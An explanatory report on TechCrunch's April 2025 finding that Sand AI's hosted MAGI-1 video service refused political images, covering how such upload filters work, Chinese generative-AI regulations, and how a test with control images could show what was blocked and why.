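# TechCrunch's April 2025 report that Sand AI's hosted video service blocked political images

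## What did TechCrunch report, and what service did it test?

In April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that a video generator run by Sand AI, a Chinese startup, refused to accept certain politically sensitive images. Visitors to the website could upload a picture, and MAGI-1, a model Sand AI had released that month, would turn it into a short video. According to TechCrunch, the images the site rejected included pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and of the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989.

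This description of TechCrunch's finding comes from search-engine summaries, not the article itself, and no independently written account has been found to confirm it. The other information here, mostly about what Sand AI offered and how it worked, comes from the company's own documents and other published work.

### Two ways to use MAGI-1

Cao Yue founded Sand AI in January 2024. On 21 April 2025 the company released MAGI-1 with open weights, so others could download the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own machines. ComfyUI Wiki's news item *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1* lists two sizes, with 24 billion and 4.5 billion parameters. The smaller model came out after the larger one, on 30 April, according to the release log in AlphaNeural's *MAGI-1*, a copy of the model's documentation.

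That documentation also linked to a website where people could make videos without downloading anything. This is a hosted service, meaning that the model runs on the company's own servers and people reach it through a website or a programming interface. TechCrunch's finding applies only to the hosted service, which is easy to confuse with the download because both were called MAGI-1.

Most people who tried MAGI-1 in its first week probably had to use the website, because few had the hardware to run the model themselves. The files in Sand AI's *MAGI-1* repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, came to 172 gigabytes. For the full 24-billion-parameter model, ComfyUI Wiki recommended eight Nvidia H100 or H800 chips, which are data-centre hardware. For the most compressed version, it recommended four of those chips or eight RTX 4090s, which are high-end gaming cards. The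 4.5-billion-parameter model needs only one RTX 4090, but it came out nine days after the launch.

### Where a refusal falls in the process

MAGI-1 can make a video from a text description alone, continue an existing video, or animate a still picture. TechCrunch's finding is about the last function, called image-to-video.

MAGI-1 is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise added to real footage. To make a new video, it starts from noise and removes it over a number of steps, guided by the user's text. According to Sand AI's technical report, *MAGI-1* (2025), the model works through a video in chunks of 24 frames, or one second at the usual cinema rate. It removes noise from all the frames in a chunk together and starts the next chunk once the current one is clean enough, with up to four in progress at once. The noise therefore increases from the earliest chunk to the latest. The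 model uses the earlier chunks to guide each new one, which keeps the motion continuous.

The model treats an uploaded picture as a first frame that is already free of noise, then generates everything that comes after it.

On a hosted service, then, a good deal has to happen in order. The user's browser sends the picture to the company's server. The service accepts it or refuses it. If it accepts, software compresses the picture into the form the model works with, the model generates the chunks, and the server sends back a finished video. A check at the second of these steps is an input filter: it accepts or refuses a user's text or image before the model generates anything. (How such a filter might recognise a particular picture is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

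If the service refused the pictures on upload, as TechCrunch reported, MAGI-1 never processed them. The refusal is therefore evidence about the website, not about what the model's weights would have produced from the same pictures. Someone running a downloaded copy of the model doesn't need to upload anything to the site. ComfyUI Wiki describes a script in which the user sets the mode, the text prompt, the location of an image on their own disk and the place to save the result. None of these settings concerns political content. The code could still contain a check that the settings don't show, but anyone who has the code can edit it.

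The weights may still have political limits, since Sand AI could in principle have trained the model on footage with sensitive subjects removed. The data section of the *MAGI-1* report describes filters for poor quality and for duplicates, but none for political content. This is only weak evidence that the weights have no such limits, because a company need not publish every filter it applies, and a video collection can contain little footage of some subjects even if nobody filtered it.

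Such a gap in the training data would perhaps matter less for image-to-video than one would expect. A model trained without any photographs of the 1989 protests would still receive one from the user, and would only have to generate the movement of the people and tanks. The gap ought to matter more when the user supplies only text, since the subject's appearance then has to come from what the model learned in training.

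There is good evidence from language models that political restrictions can be built into a model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how such models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, points to R1, a text model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Smaller models trained on R1's output show similar censorship-like behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour comes at least partly from training and not only from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. It is not known whether something similar is true of a video generator such as MAGI-1, and finding out would require testing the weights.

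### The images

The summaries of TechCrunch's report name five subjects:

- Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and criticism or mockery of the Party's leaders is among the things that Chinese censors police most closely.
- Tiananmen Square, in central Beijing, was the centre of the 1989 pro-democracy protests, which the army put down with great loss of life and which the authorities have kept out of public discussion ever since.
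- Tank Man is the unidentified person whom photographers caught blocking a line of tanks near the square on 5 June 1989, the day after the crackdown, and the picture has become the best-known emblem of those events.
- The Taiwanese flag stands for a government separate from Beijing's, while Beijing holds that Taiwan, which has governed itself since 1949, is part of China.
- Hong Kong protest imagery recalls the mass demonstrations of 2019, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China and grew into a broader challenge to Beijing's authority over the city.

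The subjects on this list are familiar to people who study Chinese censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that Chinese language models restrict discussion of Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, the 1989 protests and criticism of Party leaders. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 politically sensitive images to test models that describe pictures. Their ten topics include Hong Kong in 2019, Taiwan's sovereignty, the Party's leadership and iconography, and historical events, so all five reported subjects would fit in their collection. This makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it, because someone guessing would probably list the same predictable subjects.

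One of the five, Tiananmen Square, is ambiguous because it is also a tourist sight and a stage for state ceremonies, and ordinary photographs of it circulate freely in China. Yang and colleagues class an image as highly sensitive if its subject has a record of censorship or suppression, such as Tank Man, and as low in sensitivity if it is close to politics but officially acceptable, such as the standard portrait of Mao Zedong. A postcard view of the square would seem to be low in sensitivity, unlike a photograph of the crowds in 1989. The summaries do not specify which kind of picture Sand AI's website refused, so it is unclear whether the filter was broad enough to block postcard views too.

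### How TechCrunch tested the service, and what Sand AI replied

No permitted source describes the test, so it is unclear how many pictures TechCrunch uploaded, how often it tried each one, from which country and in which language it used the site, and what message the site returned. It is also unclear whether the testers tried altered copies of a refused picture, which would have revealed something about the filter.

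The most important unknown is which images the service accepted. A website that refuses a photograph of Xi Jinping might be refusing all heads of government, perhaps to prevent deepfakes. Uploading photographs of a few other leaders would settle that, and images of other countries' flags and street protests would provide the same check for those categories. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* makes this sort of comparison for Kling, another Chinese video generator, which blocks material that conflicts with Chinese government policy but can produce a video of the White House on fire. That contrast is much harder to explain as general caution about politics. TechCrunch may well have run similar comparisons with MAGI-1, but nothing outside its article shows whether it did.

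Yang and colleagues ran a thorough test in the main part of their study. They showed each of 200 images, including 45 low-sensitivity controls, to nine models, three times with instructions in Chinese and three times in English, for 10,800 trials in all. A news story shouldn't be expected to do this much, and a flat refusal needs less statistical care than a slanted description. A handful of uploads can show that a block exists, but it takes more to establish which images it covers.

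The sources consulted also contain no statement from Sand AI confirming, denying or explaining the refusals. The company may still have replied to TechCrunch, or posted something that later accounts did not pick up.

### Later tests

A search found no later tests of Sand AI's hosted service, or of the MAGI-1 weights on political images. The closest research compares open and hosted video models in general, and neither of the two benchmarks below is known to include MAGI-1.

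*VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for the trustworthiness of video models, includes a measure of how often harmful text prompts get past a model's defences. The rate was always 100% for the open models, because they had no built-in refusal or filter. Two hosted models, Luma and Amazon's Nova Reel, use blacklists and other moderation, and they let fewer prompts through in the most sensitive categories. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is closer to the Sand AI case, because its tests give the model a picture as well as text. It finds two commercial models markedly safer than three open ones and attributes this to the guardrails that companies build around their products.

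This is the pattern one would expect if Sand AI's website had a filter and its downloadable model did not. But the pattern comes from other companies' products, and the harms tested are mostly things like sexual content, not pictures that offend a particular government. *SafeGen-Bench* does have a category for celebrities and political sensitivity, and one of the open models, Open-Sora-Plan, did well in it. Such results call for caution, because *VMDT* found that models often failed to produce the harmful video when prompts described more complicated scenes, probably because they couldn't generate the scene and not because they were safer. Similarly, if someone runs the MAGI-1 weights on a picture of Tank Man and gets a poor video, it will be hard to tell whether the model is restricted or just can't animate the scene well. A sensible check would be to run a similar picture with a different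 person and different tanks.

Research by Yang and colleagues gives another reason to test the weights. They followed four generations of image-describing models from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that outright refusals fell while descriptions favouring the government's position rose. Users can see when an upload is refused and go elsewhere. It would be harder to notice if a video model accepted the picture and changed what happened next without telling the user. Nobody has reported MAGI-1 doing this, but a test that only counted refusals would miss it.

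### Sand AI's products since then

Sand AI has since replaced MAGI-1 with a much larger model, whose first version, MAGI-2 Preview, came out on 5 August 2026. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026), the model has 114 billion parameters, uses about 6 billion of them at a time, and turns text, or text and a still picture, into ten-second videos with sound. Its weights are open, and the official model card, *MAGI-2 Preview*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify the model with few conditions.

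The full model followed on 24 November 2026. Sand AI's announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026), says it has 480 billion parameters, with about 28 billion in use at a time, and can generate up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound. Users can supply up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips per request, and can edit existing footage. An input filter for this service would have to inspect far more than the single image that started a MAGI-1 video.

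For now, people can use the full model only as a hosted service. Sand AI promised an open release "soon" but did not publish the weights with the announcement. 杨 (2026) reports in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, a news item on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that businesses and developers must apply for access to the programming interface and that strategic partners come first. Individuals can use the model through LibTV, a separate platform, and VidMuse, an official Sand AI partner, also offers it. High-definition video costs 0.5 yuan per second, and the shortest video is four seconds, so running all 200 of Yang and colleagues' images through the model once at that length would cost about 400 yuan at most.

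Cost, then, is hardly an obstacle to a new test, but working out who blocked an image might be. In April 2025 Sand AI both made the model and ran the website, so any refusal there was its own. If LibTV or VidMuse rejected a picture of Tank Man today, the filter could belong to the platform or to Sand AI, and an outsider without the model's weights would struggle to tell which. MAGI-2 Preview is easier to examine because it accepts a still picture and anyone with the hardware can run it without going through a company's servers.

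## How could the service have recognised the images?

An image-level filter bases its decision on the picture itself, not on the file name or the text the user types with it. Suppose someone uploads a portrait of Xi Jinping called "photo1.jpg" and asks for a video of a man waving. A filter that checks only text would allow this, so if the service refuses the upload, some software must have examined the picture.

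How Sand AI's software recognised the images is unknown. There are four common methods, each of which recognises some pictures and misses others, and a service can combine them.

### Four kinds of filter

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes. A service can block files by keeping a list of forbidden files' hashes and checking each upload's hash against it, which takes almost no time. But even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. If two news sites save the same photograph of Tank Man at different sizes, a list containing one file won't catch the other. To block pictures on five subjects this way, Sand AI would have needed to list the exact files that TechCrunch happened to upload, which seems unlikely.

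Text recognition reads any writing in a picture and compares it with a list of forbidden words. It can catch a slogan on a banner or a screenshot of a banned article, even if no censor has seen that picture. It can't recognise a face or a flag. This method might explain a refusal of some Hong Kong protest pictures, because protesters carry banners, but not of the Taiwanese flag, which has no writing on it.

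Visual-similarity matching checks whether an image looks like any in a stored list. It also uses a fingerprint, but one designed to change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so near copies match too.

In an example with invented settings, the software shrinks each picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. Two pictures match if their fingerprints differ in 10 or fewer bits. A resized copy of a listed photograph might differ from the original in only 4 bits, so it would match. An unrelated picture would fall well outside the limit, because about 32 of its bits would differ by chance.

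If every bit were an independent coin flip, an unrelated picture would come within 10 bits of a listed one only about once in 100 million comparisons. Real pictures often share features, such as a bright sky at the top, so accidental matches happen more often than this. A higher threshold would catch copies that had been altered more heavily, but it would also produce more accidental matches.

Similarity matching recognises particular pictures, not their subjects. Several photographers photographed Tank Man from slightly different positions, and matching against a list with only one of their photographs might miss the others. It would almost certainly miss a new photograph of Xi.

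An image classifier is a trained model that can assign labels, such as a named person or a flag, to images it has never seen. *SafeVision* (2025), a research model for filtering images, has a political category that covers flags, slogans, memes and propaganda posters. A classifier can only apply the labels it has, and it can both miss images it should flag and flag images it shouldn't. Faces and flags suit it well because they look much the same from one picture to the next. Tank Man is harder because his face isn't visible in the famous photographs and he is identified by the scene. A classifier might label the picture "tank" but have no label for the event.

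A classifier is therefore the most natural explanation for the reported refusal of Xi's picture, while similarity matching would be enough to catch the Tank Man image. But if TechCrunch used a widely published portrait of Xi, matching it against a good list of images could also have worked. Testing the service with a new photograph of Xi would distinguish the two explanations, because only a classifier should recognise it.

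### How WeChat filtered pictures

The most detailed public evidence about image filters in a Chinese service concerns WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. It dates from 2018 and 2019, so it doesn't show what a startup would have built in 2025.

For *(Can't) Picture This* (2018), Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship, posted pictures to WeChat's social feed from an account registered outside China. After 60 seconds, the researchers checked whether an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number could see the pictures. WeChat hid blocked pictures from mainland accounts without telling the person who posted them.

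The researchers found two filters, one of which read text in images. They made pictures of 876 keyword combinations that WeChat already blocked in group chats, and 309 of the pictures triggered the filter. It caught 101 of the 258 combinations about Xi Jinping, but 14 of the 17 about particular events, mostly the 1989 protests.

The other filter compared each picture with a blacklist of specific images. To check that it wasn't a classifier, the researchers altered 15 blocked pictures in a way that moved the pixels but left the subject obvious to a person, and WeChat accepted all 15. When they made the same change to sample pictures for a classifier that Tencent sold to other companies, the classifier's labels stayed the same. This is strong evidence that WeChat was matching particular pictures. Citizen Lab suggests that WeChat chose a blacklist because a company can add any picture that starts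 to spread, or that an official complains about, whatever its subject.

Both filters took seconds to run, too long for a chat in which pictures should arrive immediately. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) describes Tencent's solution. When a user sent a picture, the server computed its hash using MD5, a common hash function, and looked it up in an index of files already judged sensitive. If the hash was there, WeChat blocked the picture. Otherwise, WeChat delivered it and queued it for the slower text and similarity checks. If either check found the picture sensitive, the system added its hash to the index so that WeChat would block the same file next time.

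The researchers confirmed that the function was MD5 by using a known flaw in it, which lets someone construct two different files with the same hash. They built such a pair from a picture of the dissident Liu Xiaobo and the Citizen Lab's own logo. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo too.

In May 2019 WeChat blocked one file of the Tank Man photograph in one-to-one chats but delivered others that looked identical. Tencent had apparently taken the photograph off its blacklist but left old hashes in the index. Someone who tried only one file could easily have misjudged the company's policy at the time.

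Sand AI would have had less need for such an index. Making a video takes much longer than delivering a chat message, so a user would hardly notice a few extra seconds spent checking the picture.

### Ready-made filters

A small company can buy image moderation as a service instead of building it. Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, sells one such service, and its *Image Moderation 2.0* lists politically sensitive content among the things the basic version detects. According to its *Image Moderation V2.0 API*, the customer's software sends in a picture and receives an overall risk level and labels for what the picture may contain, usually with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The customer then decides what to refuse.

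Customers outside China can use a version of Alibaba Cloud's image moderation service that runs in Singapore. The label table for this version, in *Synchronous moderation API for Image Moderation 2.0*, includes four labels for political figures and a separate one for leaders' names in text. Other labels cover the Chinese flag, flags in general, crowds, military equipment and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

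For other versions of the product, Alibaba Cloud defines the four kinds of political figure as current or former leaders, leaders' relatives, provincial or municipal officials, and foreign leaders and their families. Customers can switch each label on or off. If the definitions are the same in Singapore, a company there could refuse pictures of Xi and accept pictures of foreign presidents by changing its settings.

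The Singapore service also lets customers supply their own libraries of forbidden images. If an upload closely resembles one of them, the service returns a label with a special ending, and in that case the score measures similarity. One product therefore offers text recognition, similarity matching and classification. The service has no label for Tank Man, but a customer who wanted to block him could add the photographs to a library.

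Tiananmen Square has its own label in the mainland service for checking AI-generated pictures, but not in the international equivalent. The label's description covers any content related to the square, so a company that refused everything with this label might well block ordinary scenic photos of it.

The price of checking images would hardly have deterred a startup. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0* lists its check on AI-generated pictures at 15 yuan per 10,000 calls for the mainland version and 30 yuan for the international one. Even the higher price is 0.003 yuan per picture, while the shortest high-definition video from MAGI-2 costs 2 yuan.

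No known source links Sand AI to this product. Alibaba updated the Singapore table in December 2025, so the labels may have been different when TechCrunch ran its test. Sand AI could also have written its own filter or used another supplier's. Huawei Cloud's *Image Moderation*, for example, has labels for crowds and political symbols. In 2018, years before MAGI-1, Citizen Lab noted that Tencent was advertising a tool to detect political content in images.

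### What a refusal shows from outside

Users whose pictures are refused usually can't tell which part of the system was responsible. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, identifies the part responsible for refusals in five Chinese chatbots: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

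They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked every chatbot all 240 versions five times in March 2025, the month before MAGI-1 came out. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers to read messages that never appeared on the screen.

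The traffic showed blocks at three stages: before the chatbot processed the question, around its web search, and while it was sending its answer. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. With DeepSeek, a block on the question looked on screen like an ordinary refusal. Without the traffic, the researchers could not have told it apart from a block on the answer or a refusal the model had learned in training.

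TechCrunch's finding, as the summaries describe it, is the weaker kind of evidence because it shows only that the site refused certain pictures. The check could have run in the user's browser, on Sand AI's server or at an outside supplier. If the refusal came some time after the upload, the model might have made a video that a later check rejected. Inspecting the network traffic might have settled this, because error messages sometimes identify the stage at which the check ran (Qwen's included the word "input"), but no known source reports that anyone did so.

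Repeating the test may not show clearly whether the service checked the uploaded image or the finished video. Ablove and colleagues found that chatbots blocked questions very consistently, with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocking the same questions before answering in all five runs. Blocks on answers were erratic. Of the 349 queries that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked every time, presumably because a chatbot words its answer differently on each run. But an image-to-video service starts its output from the user's own picture. A video made from a portrait of Xi will show Xi every time, so a check on finished videos could be just as consistent as an input filter. The timing of a refusal is a better clue, because the service would not have time to generate a video before refusing almost immediately.

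The researchers also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found input blocking just as consistent there. WeChat, by contrast, hid pictures only from mainland accounts. Foreign users of a Chinese AI service may therefore be subject to political filtering even where older Chinese platforms would not have applied it to them.

### Control images

The pictures of other leaders, flags and protests mentioned earlier would serve as control images, which resemble the sensitive pictures but lack the feature suspected of triggering the filter. They can show whether a filter responds to Xi in particular, to any political leader or to any famous face.

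Services outside China also filter uploaded pictures. Google Cloud's documentation for Veo, Google's video generator, includes an error message for input images that break its rules. In *Veo3.1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user Piyush_Vaish reported that Veo had refused a picture for showing a celebrity when the person in it was not one. A celebrity check like this might block a portrait of Xi even without a political rule.

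The labels in Alibaba Cloud's Singapore service show which controls would be useful, because many of them are much broader than the reported subjects:

| Reported subject | Closest label in the Singapore service | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Political figures | Leaders of other countries |
| Taiwanese flag | Flags in general | Flags of Japan and Brazil |
| Tiananmen Square | Crowds, if the square is full | Red Square and Trafalgar Square, both full and empty |
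| Tank Man | Historical nihilism, military equipment | Tanks on a street in another country |
| Hong Kong protests | Crowds | Street protests in Paris |

If the site refused the Taiwanese flag but accepted the Japanese and Brazilian ones, it could not be applying a general rule against flags. If it refused all three, the case for political censorship would be much weaker. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with models that describe pictures. They asked whether the gap between Chinese and other models was specific to politically sensitive images or a by-product of different training. They found that the gap was concentrated on the sensitive images.

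One control image per subject isn't enough, because a filter's blacklist can contain unexpected images. In a 2019 study, Citizen Lab uploaded images from deleted WeChat posts to Qzone, another Tencent platform, and found 220 that it blocked. One showed the primatologist Jane Goodall with an infant chimpanzee. Others looked harmless but came from articles on sensitive subjects, which suggests that Tencent had blacklisted every picture in those articles. A tester who used such a picture as a control would wrongly conclude that the filter was very broad.

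The number of controls a tester needs depends on how precise the answer must be. Suppose a site refuses a share *p* of all portraits of foreign leaders, and a tester uploads 10 chosen at random. The chance that the site accepts all 10 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.26. So if the site accepts all 10, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 controls without a refusal, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

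By the same arithmetic, if the site refused all of 10 randomly chosen portraits of Xi, its true refusal rate for such portraits would be at least about 74%. Testing 10 portraits of Xi and 10 of other leaders could therefore show that a site treats Xi very differently, but it would reveal little about rare exceptions.

These figures hold only if the tester draws the pictures at random from a defined collection, such as the official portraits of all serving heads of government. Ten leaders chosen from memory would be a biased sample, probably skewed towards the most famous. Uploading one portrait ten times wouldn't count as ten controls either, because an input filter is likely to return the same result each time.

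## Why might Sand AI have blocked them?

Even a careful test could show only which images the website refused, not why. Chinese law may have required Sand AI to block them. The company may instead have blocked more than the law required, to stay out of trouble. Or it may have been applying general content rules that video services outside China also have, such as a ban on using people's pictures without their consent.

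### What Chinese law required

China's main rules for services like this one are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023).

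Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert the state, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. It doesn't mention any particular person, flag or event, so each company has to infer that a video of Tank Man would probably be prohibited.

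Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

An older set of rules more closely describes an input filter. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using AI to create or alter media, and 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) has regulated it since January 2023. Under Article 10, a provider must use software or human reviewers to check users' inputs and the service's outputs. It must also maintain a library of features for recognising "illegal and undesirable" information. A company under these rules therefore has to check uploaded pictures for undesirable content as well as illegal content.

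The most detailed technical requirements at the time of TechCrunch's test dated from February 2024. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated them, they list more than 30 safety risks and include guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on these requirements, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, four days after MAGI-1 came out. The standard tells providers to check users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means. It did not take effect until November, so it can't have created a legal duty in April, although a draft had been public since 2024.

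China has added several rules since then. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes labelling requirements for AI-generated content from September 2025, ethics reviews from March 2026 and rules for AI companions from July 2026. It also covers draft rules on digital humans. As the guide summarises them, none of these creates a new category of forbidden political content, so they would not have required a filter built for the 2023 rules to block new political subjects.

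### Did the rules reach a website open to foreign users?

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public is exempt. 抚顺市公安局's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer document, repeats this exemption. Whether the Measures apply depends on where the users are, not where the company is registered. They probably applied to Sand AI's website if people in mainland China could sign up, but probably not if the company offered it only abroad. It is not known which was the case.

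The deep synthesis rules instead cover the use of the technology "within the territory" of China to provide internet information services, without specifying where the users must be. Read literally, they could apply to a company that runs its service from China only for foreign customers. The English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the words about territory, so someone relying on it might think the rules had no geographical limit.

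Archived copies of the website's home page and sign-up form from April 2025 might show whether Sand AI was treating it as a domestic service. The deep synthesis rules require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card. Providers that have filed their algorithms must also display the filing number prominently.

The regulator's filing lists are another place to look. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, describes two filings. The first covers a company's algorithm and is due within ten working days after the service launches. The second covers the generative AI service itself and goes through the provincial internet regulator to the national one, which publishes the result. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, companies must complete the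 second filing before launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025.

Web searches found no entry for Sand AI in the filing lists, but this is weak evidence because the lists were not checked line by line and a company may appear under a registered Chinese name that looks nothing like its brand. The lists are also long. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* counts 487 algorithms in one batch from August 2024.

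If the website opened on the day of MAGI-1's release, Sand AI had until early May, after TechCrunch's report, to file its algorithm. An entry in the registry would suggest that the company expected to serve the mainland public. A missing entry could mean that it served only foreigners, filed late or ignored the rule. Sand AI might have had to file even if it supplied the model to other businesses. 汉坤 (2023), an earlier guide from Han Kun, concludes that both the company running an application and the company supplying its model have to file.

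### Caution beyond the law

A company has good reason to block more than such rules require, because the prohibited categories are vague and a penalty for missing something would hurt it much more than annoying a user. Under the deep synthesis rules, the authorities can make a provider stop registering new users or suspend other services if they find a serious security risk.

This leads to overblocking, as with Xi's portrait. Chinese newspapers print his picture every day, and Article 4 doesn't make photographs of him illegal. The risk is in what a user might make him do in the video. A filter that checks only the picture can't distinguish a respectful video from a mocking one, so the simplest safe policy is to refuse every picture of him.

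Caution could also explain why the block applied to users the law didn't cover. One filter for everybody is simpler to run than separate filters for China and the rest of the world. A mocking video made in Paris could still cause trouble for a company with staff and investors in China. Chinese chatbots are restricted abroad as well. Ablove and colleagues found input blocking outside China, and *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three chatbots that kept to Beijing's official positions when the test accounts were set to New York and the questions were in Chinese.

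Providers also face pressure not to block too much. Under the 2025 standard, they should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. They must test this with at least 500 harmless questions, including at least 20 on each of several subjects, such as China's political system, geography and history.

CEIAS points out that a model can pass while refusing many harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because it only has to refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions overall. In a test with 500 harmless questions, a model could refuse all 20 about history and still pass, because the limit is 25 refusals.

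Foreign customers are another reason to keep a filter narrow. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* argues that Chinese video companies will struggle to attract users abroad if they restrict content too heavily. It also describes weak enforcement of the labelling rules but effective blocking of political dissent. A company would reasonably conclude that it could neglect labels but had to block images of Tiananmen.

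It is hard to separate caution from legal duty because the law requires companies to look for "undesirable" material without defining it precisely. A company that blocks too much may believe it is complying. The clearest sign of excess caution would be blocking an image that is plainly acceptable in China, such as a postcard view of Tiananmen Square.

### Sand AI's own terms

Sand AI's published terms don't mention Chinese political restrictions. SandAI's undated *Term of Service* covers Gaga, a later video product. The contracting party is SandAI Pte. Limited, which gives an address in Singapore. The terms place disputes under California law and state that the company runs the service from the United States. Users can sign in with an email address or a Google or Discord account, and they pay in US dollars. These details suggest that the product is aimed mainly at people outside China.

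These terms allow SandAI to check content in advance and to refuse or delete any of it at its discretion, but do not oblige it to do so. This would permit a political filter but is not evidence of one, because companies commonly reserve such broad powers. The terms also forbid users from posting a photograph of another person without that person's permission.

VidMuse has nearly the same arrangement. It appeared earlier as a Sand AI partner, but SandAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) list the same Singapore company as VidMuse's provider. If VidMuse refuses a picture, the decision may well be Sand AI's.

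VidMuse's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), dated 3 November, is more specific. Users may not upload images of real people, "including celebrities or politicians", without explicit consent. They also may not upload violent images, upload copyrighted images without permission, or use the service for political campaigns or lobbying. A catch-all clause bans anything the company considers objectionable or contrary to its values. The policy has no rule about flags or protest images. It does forbid users to "undermine democratic processes or institutions", a phrase unlikely to have come from Chinese censorship rules.

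These terms are only indirect evidence about the refusals in April 2025. VidMuse's policy came more than six months later, and Gaga's terms cover a different product. The terms of the original Magi website would be much better evidence, but the sources consulted do not include them. A Singapore contract also does not settle which law applied, because the Interim Measures depend on where the users are and the deep synthesis rules depend on where the company uses the technology.

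### The images one by one

A general content rule best explains why Sand AI blocked images of Xi Jinping. A ban on pictures of politicians without their consent, like the one VidMuse later adopted, would cover him without mentioning China. It would also cover Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron, so this explanation fails if the site accepted their portraits. Chinese law explains the block less directly, because a picture of Xi is a problem only if the video harms the country's image or breaks some other rule.

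Sand AI might have blocked images of Tank Man because he is a real person and no user could get his consent, since nobody has publicly identified him. Copyright might also apply, because press photographers took the famous pictures. But a service that consistently enforced rules on either consent or copyright would have to refuse most news photographs. Chinese censorship is a simpler explanation, since the authorities suppress this image in particular.

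Chinese censors also suppress imitations of the Tank Man photograph. OECD's *Chinese AI Censorship Erases Tiananmen History* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes leaked documents about a system that flags even a banana and four apples arranged to resemble the scene. No consent or copyright rule would cover a picture of fruit, so if Sand AI's site had refused one like this, that would have been strong evidence of political filtering. There is no sign that anyone tried.

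The block on the Taiwanese flag is the hardest to explain with general rules. A flag isn't a person, isn't violent and is unlikely to raise a copyright problem. VidMuse's ban on political campaigning is also unlikely to apply, because a picture of a flag is not a campaign. China's prohibitions on separatism and undermining national unity explain the block much better.

Even so, a complete ban on the flag would probably be broader than the law requires. It was China's national flag from 1928 to 1949, so it appears in many historical photographs from the mainland. The block could also have come from a general label for flags, like the one in Alibaba Cloud's Singapore service.

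A service might block a photograph of the 1989 crowds in Tiananmen Square because it shows real people or because its subject is forbidden in China. Neither reason would explain refusing an ordinary view of the square, which breaks no obvious rule in China or elsewhere.

General rules could cover some Hong Kong protest pictures, because they often show recognisable people and sometimes show violence. Those rules would make it harder to explain why a distant photograph of a peaceful crowd was blocked. Chinese rules on separatism and social stability could apply to both kinds of picture.

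If Sand AI blocked images of Winnie the Pooh, the reason could plausibly have been either politics or copyright. Chinese internet users have compared Xi to the character for years, and censors have removed many of their jokes. The first Pooh book entered the public domain in the United States in 2022, but Disney's red-shirted version is still under copyright there. The summaries of TechCrunch's report do not mention Pooh, so Sand AI may not have blocked such images at all.

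A video service may also block characters because of copyright. After rights holders complained about Sora 2, a video generator OpenAI released in September 2025, the company tightened its controls on well-known characters, and users found that the app refused many of them. But if a service refuses Pooh and accepts Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters in their modern designs, copyright is an unlikely reason.

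### What other services blocked

Chinese companies were blocking political subjects in image generators before either set of AI rules took effect. In 2022 Baidu released a test version of ERNIE-ViLG, which made pictures from text. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* reports that the model refused prompts about Tiananmen Square and could also refuse prompts that mentioned democracy or the Chinese flag.

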